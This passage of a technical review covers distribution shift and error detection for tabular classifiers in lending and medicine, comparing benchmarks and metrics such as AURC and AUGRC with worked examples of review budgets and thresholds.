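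These are the multilayer perceptron's error rates on some of the tasks, calculated from its reported accuracies. The last column shows the result of the formula for a perfect OOD detector, assuming one row in ten is foreign.

| Prediction | Held-out population | Error, familiar rows | Error, foreign rows | Errors a perfect OOD detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | Ten schools | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41% |
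| College has a low completion rate | Certain types of college | 5.3% | 15.5% | 25% |
| Child has high blood lead | Poorer households | 2.9% | 8.0% | 23% |
| Borrower repays a home-equity credit line | Applicants beyond a cut-off in an outside risk score | 26.6% | 46.2% | 16% |
| Patient has diabetes | Racial groups left out of training | 12.3% | 16.8% | 13% |
| Household receives food stamps | Another US region | 15.9% | 18.5% | 11% |
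| Patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Emergency-room admissions | 35.2% | 38.8% | 11% |

Flagging 10% of the rows at random would catch 10% of the errors. Knowing which rows are out-of-distribution is therefore very useful for the new schools but nearly useless for food stamps and readmission.

Even these gaps probably overstate how much accuracy models lose in a typical change of population. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned models lost accuracy, and when a table had no obvious split, they chose the one with the largest loss. When they split intensive-care records by hospital for a sepsis prediction task, they found no loss. The near-perfect separation of two hospital databases in the intensive-care experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how many more errors a model makes at a new hospital.

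Accuracy on familiar rows and accuracy on foreign rows were correlated across tasks and methods (0.81). Gardner and colleagues take this as a sign that improving a model on familiar data will usually improve it on foreign data. But the correlation pools very different tasks, and the relationship can reverse within a single task. On the home-equity task, XGBoost classified 74.5% of familiar applicants and 43.1% of foreign ones correctly. CatBoost was slightly less accurate on familiar applicants (72.7%) but much more accurate on foreign ones (58.2%).

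### Which kind of shift tracks the loss

In TableShift, accuracy tends to fall more when the label rate (how common each outcome is) changes more, with a correlation of about 0.7. In-distribution accuracy and the change in label rate together explain 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic. On the home-equity task, eight of the 12 methods have exactly the same drop in accuracy, from 74.5% to 43.1%, which suggests that they give every applicant the same answer. Such a model's accuracy equals the share of applicants in the class it predicts, so the two fall by the same amount. The label rate in this task changes by 31.4 points, the same as the drop in accuracy. The blood-lead figures match in the same way, so the perceptron there probably classifies every child's level as normal.

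We can't tell from a change in the label rate whether an OOD score could find the errors. A bank's default rate can rise because it attracts poorer applicants, which is visible in the features, or because of a recession, which in the earlier example is not.

Gardner and colleagues tried to measure concept shift separately, and suggest as an exploratory finding that covariate shift may drive more of the remaining loss. Their evidence is weak. The measure of concept shift compares a network's internal vectors on the two populations and uses no outcomes, so it would be zero in the recession example. It correlates at 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift, but that correlation comes almost entirely from two intensive-care tasks, which score in the tens of billions on the covariate measure while the other 13 tasks score below 50,000.

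Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They introduced the WhyShift benchmark and tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tables. Concept shift was the most common kind. In 169 pairs of populations, a model trained on one population did significantly worse on the other, and they attributed 80% of these cases primarily to concept shift. That figure is a share of pairs, not of lost accuracy, and it covers only seven kinds of shift over time, place and demographic group, but it is better evidence on this question than the TableShift measure.

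Liu, Wang and colleagues also warn that earlier findings about how models perform may not hold when the relationship between features and outcome changes. A model's accuracy on last year's loans would then be a poor predictor of its accuracy this year.

### Missing columns and concept shift

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which studies 7,650 shifts between places in three census-based tables, attributes the frequency of concept shift in tables to variables that the tables leave out. A loan application, for example, leaves out much of what decides whether the borrower repays, whereas a photograph of a truck contains nearly everything a person needs to label it.

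Let u be a feature that the bank doesn't record. Then the chance of default given the recorded row is an average over the possible values of u:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\, p(u \mid x).$$

Suppose that among applicants with the same income and debts, the default rate is 4% for those with secure jobs and 24% for those whose employers are about to cut staff. If 5% of the applicants work for such employers, the overall default rate is 5%. If a recession raises that share to 55%, the overall rate rises to 15%. The default rate within each group hasn't changed, but the bank has a concept shift because its table doesn't distinguish the two groups.

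If the bank added a column for the employer's finances, the same recession would become a covariate shift. A detector could detect that far more applicants than usual work for struggling firms. The network might also predict their defaults correctly, which would make flagging them less necessary. A better detector can't replace the missing column, because neither the row nor the network contains the information.

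### Later periods and new institutions

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, which supplied some of the tasks in NEO-Tab. It compares 11 models on 142 datasets, selected from 1,128. It splits each dataset randomly, by time or by entity, depending on how the predictions would be used. For example, a random split suits a model used to find fraud in past transactions, but it would overstate how well a model will detect fraud in new ones, so that model has to be tested on transactions later than those it was trained on.

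How the data is split also affects how models rank. On two grouped tables, the rankings from random splits and from splits by entity had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60. Tabular foundation models did well on randomly split tables with up to 100,000 training rows, but fell behind tuned networks and boosted trees on grouped and large tables. They also trailed on tables split by time, but over half of those tables were large. After adjustment for size, the time split made no significant difference.

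The gap has since narrowed. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newest version of TabPFN matches the best alternatives on grouped and time-split tables with up to 100,000 rows, though tuned ensembles of multilayer perceptrons still lead when larger tables are included. On some grouped tables, the paper gives the TabPFN models the entity identifier, which the standard BeyondArena procedure removes, so its results aren't fully comparable with the standard BeyondArena results.

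BeyondArena mainly ranks models against one another on the same test rows. A model can lead the ranking on next year's loans and still make twice as many errors as it did on this year's. The results also don't identify which rows the models get wrong.

### Easy to date, no harder to rank

LendingClub, an American company that arranged loans between individuals, published dated loan records, so a model trained on earlier borrowers can be tested on later ones. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, trained models to predict default on LendingClub loans from January 2018 to June 2019 and tested them on later loans, up to September 2020.

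Adversarial validation means training a second classifier to tell training rows from test rows using only their features, without the loan outcomes. If it does no better than chance, the two sets look alike. Qian and colleagues got an AUROC of 96.8, so the applicants' features had changed enough to make the later loans easy to recognize. But in the same experiment, their model for predicting default ranked applicants by risk just as well on the later loans (AUROC 72.0) as on validation loans from the earlier period (71.5).

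One possible reason is that the columns include LendingClub's risk grade and the interest rate. If the company changed its rates, a familiar grade with an unfamiliar rate would show roughly when it made the loan, but the borrower would be no harder to assess. Qian and colleagues don't report which columns made the periods so different.

This second classifier is the closest thing to an OOD detector in any of these studies, though it has the advantage of training on out-of-distribution rows, which a detector normally doesn't see. TableShift, WhyShift and BeyondArena measured only predictive performance. Qian and colleagues didn't check whether the loans that looked most typical of the later period were the ones that the default model got wrong. They used the classifier's scores to choose validation data, which raised the AUROC on later loans from 72.4 to 73.3 in the best of 20 settings. They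 chose that setting by its result on the test loans, so the real gain may be smaller.

### A higher default rate that the features don't explain

In the Dutch hospital study, a model ranked another hospital's patients well, but its predicted risks were far off. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found the same pattern in older LendingClub data. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%.

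The models ranked the 2016 borrowers slightly better than the 2013 ones, with AUROCs of 62 to 66 compared with 61 to 65. But the predicted risks were off by an average of 7.1 to 8.1 percentage points. That is about as large as the 7.7-point rise in the default rate, so the models' average prediction can hardly have risen. The features they used apparently accounted for little of the increase, and an OOD score computed from the same features would probably have reflected little of it.

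Adding one constant to every predicted log-odds removed between 64% and 93% of the error in the probabilities. Shoeibi and colleagues chose the constant using the actual default rate of the 2016 loans, which a bank wouldn't know when it made them. Still, the result indicates that the predictions need correcting for all applicants, since rejecting the unusual ones would have left the predicted risks of ordinary ones too low.

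Unlike temperature scaling, such a correction can also change which predictions look suspect. If two applicants have log-odds of default of −1 and 0.8 (probabilities of 27% and 69%), the second prediction is slightly more suspect under MSP. Adding 0.5 to both log-odds raises the probabilities to 38% and 79%, which makes the first prediction clearly more suspect.

Shoeibi and colleagues trained further models on the 2016 loans and compared them with the 2013 models on the same test borrowers. The newer models' AUROCs were only 0.8 to 1.6 points higher, so there was no sign of a large change in how borrowers rank by risk. But AUROC depends only on ranking, so this comparison can't rule out every concept shift, meaning a change in the relationship between features and default. For example, if a recession multiplied everybody's odds of default by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same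 but the old predictions would be too low.

Shoeibi and colleagues also tested how large a change had to be for their method to detect it, by altering the labels of some 2016 loans according to a fixed rule. The response was small when 1.5% or 4.6% of the labels changed. It was clear only when 9.2% changed, and then only for the random forest. The method could therefore have missed smaller concept shifts. The study used no neural network and no OOD detector.

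### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The rise in the default rate may not be real. The LendingClub release that Shoeibi and colleagues used leaves out loans that were still running, and it doesn't record the loans' terms or when their status was checked. If the 2016 loans had less time to finish, early defaults could be overrepresented among those that did. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that they can't distinguish this effect from a real change in borrowers with these data.

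Qian and colleagues used a release of 1,160,066 loans but kept only the 276,685 that borrowers had fully repaid or that LendingClub had written off. Another 859,320 were still running normally. The written-off loans are 21.9% of the loans they kept but 5.2% of all loans in the release. The loans had terms of 36 or 60 months, and the data span only 33 months. If the recorded statuses date from about the end of that period, no loan had reached its last due date, and every borrower who had "fully paid" had paid early.

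Measuring a network's error rate before all the loans have finished can distort it. For example, a bank makes 1,000 three-year loans, and its network predicts that all of them will be repaid. Eventually 150 borrowers will default, so the true error rate is 15%. After one year, 60 have defaulted, 100 have repaid early and 840 are still paying. If the bank counts only the finished loans, the error rate is 60 of 160, or 37.5%. If it counts the running loans as repaid, the error rate is 6%. An engineer who compares this year's loans with older ones could therefore see the error rate rise or fall even if the borrowers have not changed.

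Hospitals face a milder version of this problem. They learn after only a month whether a patient returned within 30 days, but they may never learn that the patient went to another hospital.

If the network predicts default and the bank refuses the loan, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The loan records therefore show the network's errors only for applicants it predicted would repay. Lenders call attempts to fill in the missing outcomes "reject inference". Chen's experiment avoided this problem by simulating refusals in a table that already contained everyone's outcome.

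A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. This makes an OOD score especially hard to judge, because unusual applicants are the ones a bank is likely to refuse. Suppose a detector flags 100 newcomers whom the network expects to repay. A loan officer approves 40, and four of them default, so the observed error rate is 10%. The rate among all 100 could be from 4%, if the other 60 would all have repaid, to 64%, if none would have. The officer presumably chose the safest applicants, so the true rate is probably above 10%, but the data don't show by how much. A bank could narrow the range by approving a random sample of flagged applicants, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

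### Columns that disappear after deployment

A bank may lose a column because a credit bureau stops supplying it or a new privacy rule forbids its use. Image data has no close counterpart to this loss. Blocking a patch of a photograph hides part of an object, but the kind of information in that patch can vary from image to image, while a column such as income always holds the same kind.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, removed columns from the test rows of 12 tables, including one on credit and one on heart disease. The model still expects the original columns, so they filled each missing number with its average in the training data and each missing category with the most common one. These are the average losses in accuracy on the four two-class tables:

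| Model | 20% of columns removed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 21.8% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| TabPFN | 4.8% | 11.8% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| FT-Transformer | 2.8% | 7.7% | 13.8% | 23.2% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.4% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 18.5% |

The perceptron's performance drops least when columns are removed, perhaps partly because it relies on more columns, or because it was less accurate to begin with. Cheng and colleagues also found that the drop grows roughly in line with the removed columns' correlation with the outcome. They didn't study added columns, because a model usually ignores them. Like most of the other benchmarks, theirs measured predictive performance and didn't test any detectors.

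A detector might not flag rows whose missing values have been replaced with column averages, because this puts them at the centre of the data in those columns. With 20 uncorrelated columns, each scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared distance of a row from the overall mean is 20. If eight columns disappear and the bank fills in their averages, that figure falls to 12, so the damaged rows look more typical than intact ones.

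Replacing a column with its average can raise the Mahalanobis distance if the column is strongly correlated with another. If income and loan size have a correlation of 0.9, replacing every income with the average raises the average squared distance from 2 to about 5.3, because large loans now appear next to average incomes. If the two columns are uncorrelated, it falls from 2 to 1. A Mahalanobis or autoencoder score could therefore detect the loss of a column that others largely duplicate, but miss the loss of one that carries information of its own, which is likely to cause more errors because the remaining columns can't make up for it.

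MSP can also fail here. Suppose an applicant's high income lowers her log-odds of default by 3 and her large debts raise them by 3, so the network gives her a 50% chance of default and MSP marks the prediction as highly suspect. If the debt column is missing and replaced with an average value that contributes nothing, her predicted chance of default drops to about 5%. Her actual risk is the same as before, but the network now predicts with high confidence that she will repay.

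The bank could detect that the debts are missing with a simple check of the incoming columns, but the check wouldn't identify which of the affected predictions are now wrong.

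## An evaluation that fits tabular models

Some experiments measured how well a score separates foreign rows from the rest, and others measured how often a model is wrong after the data shifts. A bank deciding whether to run a detector needs both measurements on the same rows, along with the cost of each mistake.

### Eight steps

The sequence of steps below is a synthesis of several studies, none of which proposes the whole sequence. Individual pieces of advice marked "synthesis" were also put together this way.

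1. Name the decision and the cost of each kind of error. Refusing a good borrower and lending to a defaulter cost different amounts, and these costs set the probability at which the model should predict default. Bernhardt and colleagues fixed the decision threshold before counting errors. On their two binary tasks, they set it so that 20% of the negative cases in the validation data got a positive prediction.

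2. Split the data by time, institution or entity, depending on what will be new when the model is in use. Wu and colleagues found that most detectors look better when the test rows share merchants or patients with the training data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* splits its tables at random, so its results describe a model that keeps seeing the same population.

3. Build several shift sets in addition to an ordinary test set. Jaeger and colleagues object that tests of OOD scores mostly use new classes, although models also fail on known classes that look different. One foreign set can also mislead. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. The detectors did well on some kinds of foreign images but missed those close to the training data.

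4. Record whether each prediction is right, for familiar and foreign rows alike. For loans, this means waiting until the outcomes are final. Use the same trained model for every score where possible. A method that changes the model also changes which predictions are wrong, and Jaeger and colleagues point out that it can raise its error AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot.

5. Score errors and foreign rows separately, then together. Bernhardt and colleagues found that methods known for better OOD detection or calibration didn't reliably find more errors, so a good result on one task can't stand in for the other. The combined figure is closer to what a bank experiences, since its applicants arrive mixed.

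6. Include MSP and a simple distance as baselines. None of the more advanced methods that Bernhardt and colleagues tested beat the softmax baseline consistently across six medical image datasets. For the distance, use the nearest neighbours in the raw columns (synthesis). It doesn't need a network, and on new entities it did better than distances in TabPFN's representation.

7. Fix thresholds on in-distribution data, because the foreign rows that will matter are rarely available in advance. To answer 90% of applications, the bank sets the threshold at the score that 10% of held-out calibration rows exceed. On two-class data, Pugnana and colleagues found that methods reached the full target coverage in only 40% to 57% of resampled tests, but the shortfalls were generally small. The calibration rows should come from entities outside the training data (synthesis), since familiar entities would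 make the scores look too low.

8. Report the results by class and subgroup. Most of the methods in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark set aside the rarer class more often, which an average hides. For each group, give the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions sent to review (synthesis). Give an interval too, because groups can be small. If a score catches 10 of 15 errors among newcomers, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 42% to 85%.

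### Rare outcomes and the decision threshold

If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts "no default" for everyone is 95% accurate. It is wrong only about the borrowers who default, so finding its errors is the same task as predicting default.

A model can behave like this even if its probabilities are good. When defaults are rare, few applicants may have a chance of default above 50%, so a model with a 50% threshold predicts repayment for nearly all of them. For a predicted chance p below one half, the MSP score is p. The error AUROC of MSP therefore equals the model's AUROC for predicting default, and reporting both repeats the same result.

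In the example below, a network's probabilities are exactly right for 10,000 applicants. It predicts repayment for everyone at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the threshold to 20% makes it predict default for the 500 riskiest.

| Predicted chance of default | Applicants | Defaulters | Errors, 50% threshold | Errors, 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 12% | 1,500 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
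| 30% | 400 | 120 | 120 | 280 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 680 |

Lowering the threshold raises the error AUROC of MSP from 76.9 to 83.6. The network, the applicants and the score stay the same, but different predictions now count as errors, and 340 of the 680 errors are good borrowers whom the network would refuse. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the results could pick the higher figure, and figures from papers that use different thresholds can't be compared.

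The threshold should depend on what each kind of error costs. If lending to a defaulter costs four times as much as refusing a good borrower, the network should predict default whenever the chance of it exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Measured in units of one wrongful refusal, the 500 errors at the higher threshold, all missed defaults, cost 500 × 4 = 2,000. The lower threshold produces 680 errors but costs less, because 340 missed defaults and 340 wrongful refusals add up to 340 × 4 + 340 = 1,700.

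The lower threshold also changes which applicants most need checking. The prediction is now wrong for 70% of applicants with a predicted probability of 30%, and for 60% of those with a predicted probability of 40%. Only the predicted-class version of MSP ranks the 30% group as more suspect, so it is the right baseline.

### Choosing the foreign groups

For step 3, the most detailed advice on tabular data comes from medicine. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) recommend building three kinds of foreign groups. They take these groups from patients whom the study's entry criteria exclude, or withhold a group from training if there are too few such patients. The last column of the table adds a possible counterpart for a bank (synthesis).

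| Kind of group | Medical example | Possible counterpart in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fixed entry criteria | Another age group | Applicants with no domestic credit record |
| Outside criteria that can change over time | Patients on a ventilator | Borrowers on a payment holiday |
| New or rare condition | COVID-19 | A loan product the bank has just introduced |

They tried this on records from an intensive-care unit in Amsterdam. The task was to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of discharge, which happened in 4.9% of cases. In one test, the familiar rows described patients on their last day in the unit, and the foreign rows described patients still days from discharge. A good detector should give higher scores to patients further from discharge, and five of the six detectors did. The best was a normalizing flow, which learns the density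 of the data by transforming it step by step into a simple distribution. It was nearly perfect at detecting patients four or five days from discharge.

Zadorozhny and colleagues measured only OOD detection, and some of their groups couldn't be used to measure anything else. A patient who died in intensive care can't be readmitted, so there is no correct prediction to compare with the model's. For step 4, the outcome that the model predicts must be defined for the foreign groups.

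Zadorozhny and colleagues also advise using density-based detectors instead of the classifier's uncertainty, because classifiers can be overconfident far from the training data. That advice suits corrupted records, but not necessarily errors on ordinary patients, where the MSP baseline has been hard to beat. They warn that if few patients in the training data have the outcome, a density-based detector can flag new patients with that outcome as OOD. This is a false alarm for OOD detection, but it correctly identifies an error if the model predicts "no return" for nearly everyone, including these patients.

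One objection is that groups chosen in advance miss the shifts nobody expected. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes some prior knowledge of the groups to detect. Their main dataset ends in 2016, and nobody choosing test groups then would have included COVID-19 patients.

Their results allow a small check of how much this matters. Someone choosing a detector from the tests on expected shifts (length of stay, ventilation and medication) would probably have picked the flow, which also did well on the unexpected one. Its OOD AUROC on the COVID-19 patients was above 90, while three of the other detectors only scored above 70. But this is only one case, and many COVID-19 patients in intensive care were probably on ventilators, so the new group may have resembled one already tested. On images, which OOD score worked best changed from one foreign set to another.

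The objection is a reason to add to the chosen groups, not to drop them. Three additions would help, all of them synthesis:

- Choose the score using all the shift sets except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each set. If the choice often turns out badly, good results on the known shifts say little about a new one.
- Keep the most recent period as a test set without selecting any rows from it. It contains whatever happened, including things nobody thought to list.
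- After deployment, follow a random sample of the predictions that the detector let through. With 200 of them and an error rate of 10%, a bank would expect about 20 errors. If it finds 40, something has changed, even if every row looks ordinary.

Only the last of the three additions can reveal a concept shift that begins after testing, though for loans it can't do so until the outcomes are known.

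Zadorozhny and colleagues do not specify how to combine the results from several foreign groups. An average could hide a failure on a hard group behind good results on easy ones, so an evaluation should also report the worst result (synthesis). The researchers also suggest asking clinicians to inspect the features that contribute most to the highest scores. In the comparison of two hospital databases, this might have shown whether the detectors responded to the patients' health or to how often a machine stored their heart rate.

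### Areas under the risk-coverage curve

To calculate the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, sort the n test rows from least to most suspect, let e_k be the number of errors among the first k, and average the selective risk, e_k/k, over all k:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{k}.$$

Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC as the main measure for error detection because it reflects both the accuracy of the model and the quality of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AURC combines the two badly, because an error among the most trusted rows counts at every coverage and is divided by a very small k at low coverage.

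Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with three rankings of 20 predictions. The example here uses ten loans, with two errors in each ranking. Position 1 is the loan whose prediction is the most trustworthy according to the score.

| | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the two errors | 1 and 10 | 5 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
| Error AUROC | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.194 |
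| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Rankings 1 and 2 have the same accuracy and error AUROC, but ranking 1 has twice the AURC, which is supposed to mean that it is worse. Ranking 3 is worse than ranking 1 by AUROC but better by AURC. Nearly all of the excess comes from the single error in position 1.

The last row of the table is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It divides the errors by all n rows instead of by the k accepted ones:

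$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{n}.$$

With ten loans, an error in position 1 adds 29 times as much to the AURC as an error in position 10. For the AUGRC, the ratio is 10, and an error's weight falls by the same amount from each position to the next.

The AUGRC also has a simple relationship to the usual measures. If a is the accuracy and A is the error AUROC written as a fraction, then

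$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

This holds for large samples; with ten loans, the plain average is slightly higher. AUGRC is the chance that, of two rows drawn at random, the model misclassifies the first and the score ranks it as more reliable than the second. For a model with 95% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.025 with a random score, about 0.011 with a score whose error AUROC is 80, and 0.001 with a perfect score.

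Traub and colleagues used the new measure to recompute the results of the image benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. The top three of the 13 scores changed on five of the six datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the AURC was better for the network that was less accurate and ranked its errors less well. The more accurate network made 446 errors, and a few that it made with high confidence raised its AURC. The images with such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

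This flaw is probably more serious on tabular data. An applicant with a 1% chance of default will occasionally default, and a hospital will sometimes record the wrong outcome. Both cause errors among the most trusted rows that no score could reasonably have flagged, and a few such errors could determine which score has the lowest AURC.

The formula also shows that the AUGRC is useful when models differ in accuracy or errors differ in cost. With one fixed model and equal costs, a is constant, so the AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as the error AUROC. When costs differ, e_k can be the money lost on the first k rows instead of the number of errors, whereas the AUROC can only separate right predictions from wrong ones.

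Neither area measures performance at the single threshold a bank uses. Traub and colleagues keep selective risk for that purpose, since it gives the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 applications, and reviewing 1,000 applications catches 300 of the errors. The selective risk is 700/9,000, or 7.8%, and the generalized risk is 700/10,000, or 7%. The bank can multiply the generalized risk by its number of applications to find how many errors remain.

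### One measure for errors and foreign inputs

The last part of step 5 needs a measure that covers both tasks. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compare two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with ordinary training and the other with patches from other images pasted into its training images. The second network was better at recognizing handwritten digits as out-of-distribution but worse at ranking its own errors, so separate measures for the two tasks don't settle which network is more reliable.

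Their system uses two scores, each with its own threshold. One score judges whether the input is foreign, and the other, MSP in their experiments, judges whether the prediction is right. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes both. Li and colleagues evaluate it with two measures, named DS for "double scoring":

- DS-F1 combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, with recall, the share of all familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. It is the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of the two) that any pair of thresholds reaches.
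- DS-AURC extends the AURC. Coverage is the share of familiar inputs accepted, and the risk counts accepted errors plus every accepted foreign input. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so the measure takes the pair with the lowest risk at each level and then averages.

They tested these measures on the near and far foreign sets of the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives areas as percentages, where lower is better. For a single score, it gives the ordinary AURC on the same mix of images.

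| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 20.3 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Mahalanobis alone | 34.0 | 46.5 | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| MSP and energy | 19.8 | 34.2 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 20.2 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| MSP and nearest neighbours | 19.7 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 7.9 |

Li and colleagues found that adding a distance to MSP helped most on out-of-distribution sets far from the training data and little on near ones. This matters for tables because a loan application from outside the training distribution usually resembles those within it.

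They conclude that two scores consistently beat one, but the measures partly guarantee this result. The best pair of thresholds can always include one that lets every input through, so adding a second score, even a column of random numbers, can never make DS-F1 or DS-AURC worse. Both measures also use thresholds chosen on the test images, but a bank can't choose thresholds on next year's applicants.

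One experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues chose thresholds for a network trained on CIFAR-100 using CIFAR-10 as the foreign set, then tested them with handwritten digits as the foreign set. The second score was ReAct, the energy variant that caps large internal values. These are the F1 scores:

| Thresholds | MSP alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on the validation images | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
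| Best possible on the test images | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

The second score still added 1.1 points over the better single score, but tuning thresholds to the wrong foreign set lowered performance by 5.9 points. This supports step 7, although Li and colleagues didn't test thresholds chosen from familiar images alone.

Both measures count every accepted foreign input as a failure. This is correct for new classes but not for covariate shift, so the measures need a change before they suit most tables. Suppose a bank accepts predictions for 900 familiar applicants, with 45 errors, and for 100 applicants from a new population, with 20 errors. The risk in DS-AURC is (45 + 100)/1,000, or 14.5%, but the bank's error rate is (45 + 20)/1,000, or 6.5%. A bank should count only the wrong predictions, whichever population they come from (synthesis).

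The result also depends on the mix of rows. If the bank accepted 300 newcomers with the same error rate, the DS-AURC risk would be 345/1,200, or 28.8%, and the real error rate 8.8%. A joint figure is therefore meaningful only if the test contains foreign rows in about the proportion the bank expects, or if the evaluation reports results for several proportions (synthesis).

The newer measures have less of a record on tables than the simpler ones:

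| Measure | Data in the experiments described |
|---|---|
| OOD AUROC | Many tables and images |
| Selective error at a fixed coverage | 24 tables and 20 image datasets (Pugnana and colleagues) |
| AURC | Images (Jaeger and colleagues) |
| AUGRC | Images (Traub and colleagues) |
| DS-F1 and DS-AURC | Images (Li and colleagues) |

Their formulas use only the scores, the predictions, the true outcomes and, for the joint measures, the origin of each row, so they do not require images.

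### What a review budget buys

Pugnana and colleagues note that a bank can set its coverage based on the number of cases its staff can handle. Suppose a bank can afford 1,000 manual reviews at 40 each, every uncorrected error costs it 2,000, and the reviewers correct every error they see.

If 30% of the reviewed cases are errors, the reviews save 300 × 2,000 = 600,000 and cost 40,000, for a net gain of 560,000. If the bank picked the cases at random and 10% of all predictions were wrong, the reviews would save 200,000, for a net gain of 160,000. The score is therefore worth the difference, 400,000, because random reviews would have gained the other 160,000 anyway.

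A review pays for itself if the chance of an error is above 40/2,000, or 2%. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.02. Here, even randomly chosen cases have an error rate above 2%, so the bank would gain from hiring more reviewers, whichever score it uses.

The same calculation gives the monetary value of OOD detection. In the earlier example with 10,000 applications, 200 were foreign and had an error rate of 30%, while the rest had an error rate of 10%. A perfect OOD detector would send all 200 to review. If the other 800 reviews went to random familiar applicants, the reviewers would see 60 + 80 = 140 errors, for a net gain of 240,000. That is more than the gain from random reviews but less than half the gain from the error score.

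However, the assumption that reviewers correct every error favours the error score. Many errors on ordinary applicants come from chance events, such as a divorce or a redundancy, that a loan officer reading the same file can't foresee either. An income with a misplaced decimal point is much easier to correct. Bernhardt and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's wrong prediction can mislead even expert readers.

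Suppose the officers correct 20% of the errors on ordinary applicants and 80% of the errors on foreign applicants. If all 300 errors that the error score found were on ordinary applicants, the officers would correct 60 of them, for a net gain of 80,000. With the OOD detector, they would correct 48 of the 60 errors on foreign applicants and 16 of the 80 on ordinary applicants, for a net gain of 88,000. The OOD detector would then have a slightly larger net gain, even though it finds fewer than half as many errors.

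These correction rates are invented, but a bank could measure its own. It could give officers old applications, some ordinary and some foreign, with the outcomes hidden, and count how many of the network's errors the officers correct and how many of its correct predictions they overturn.
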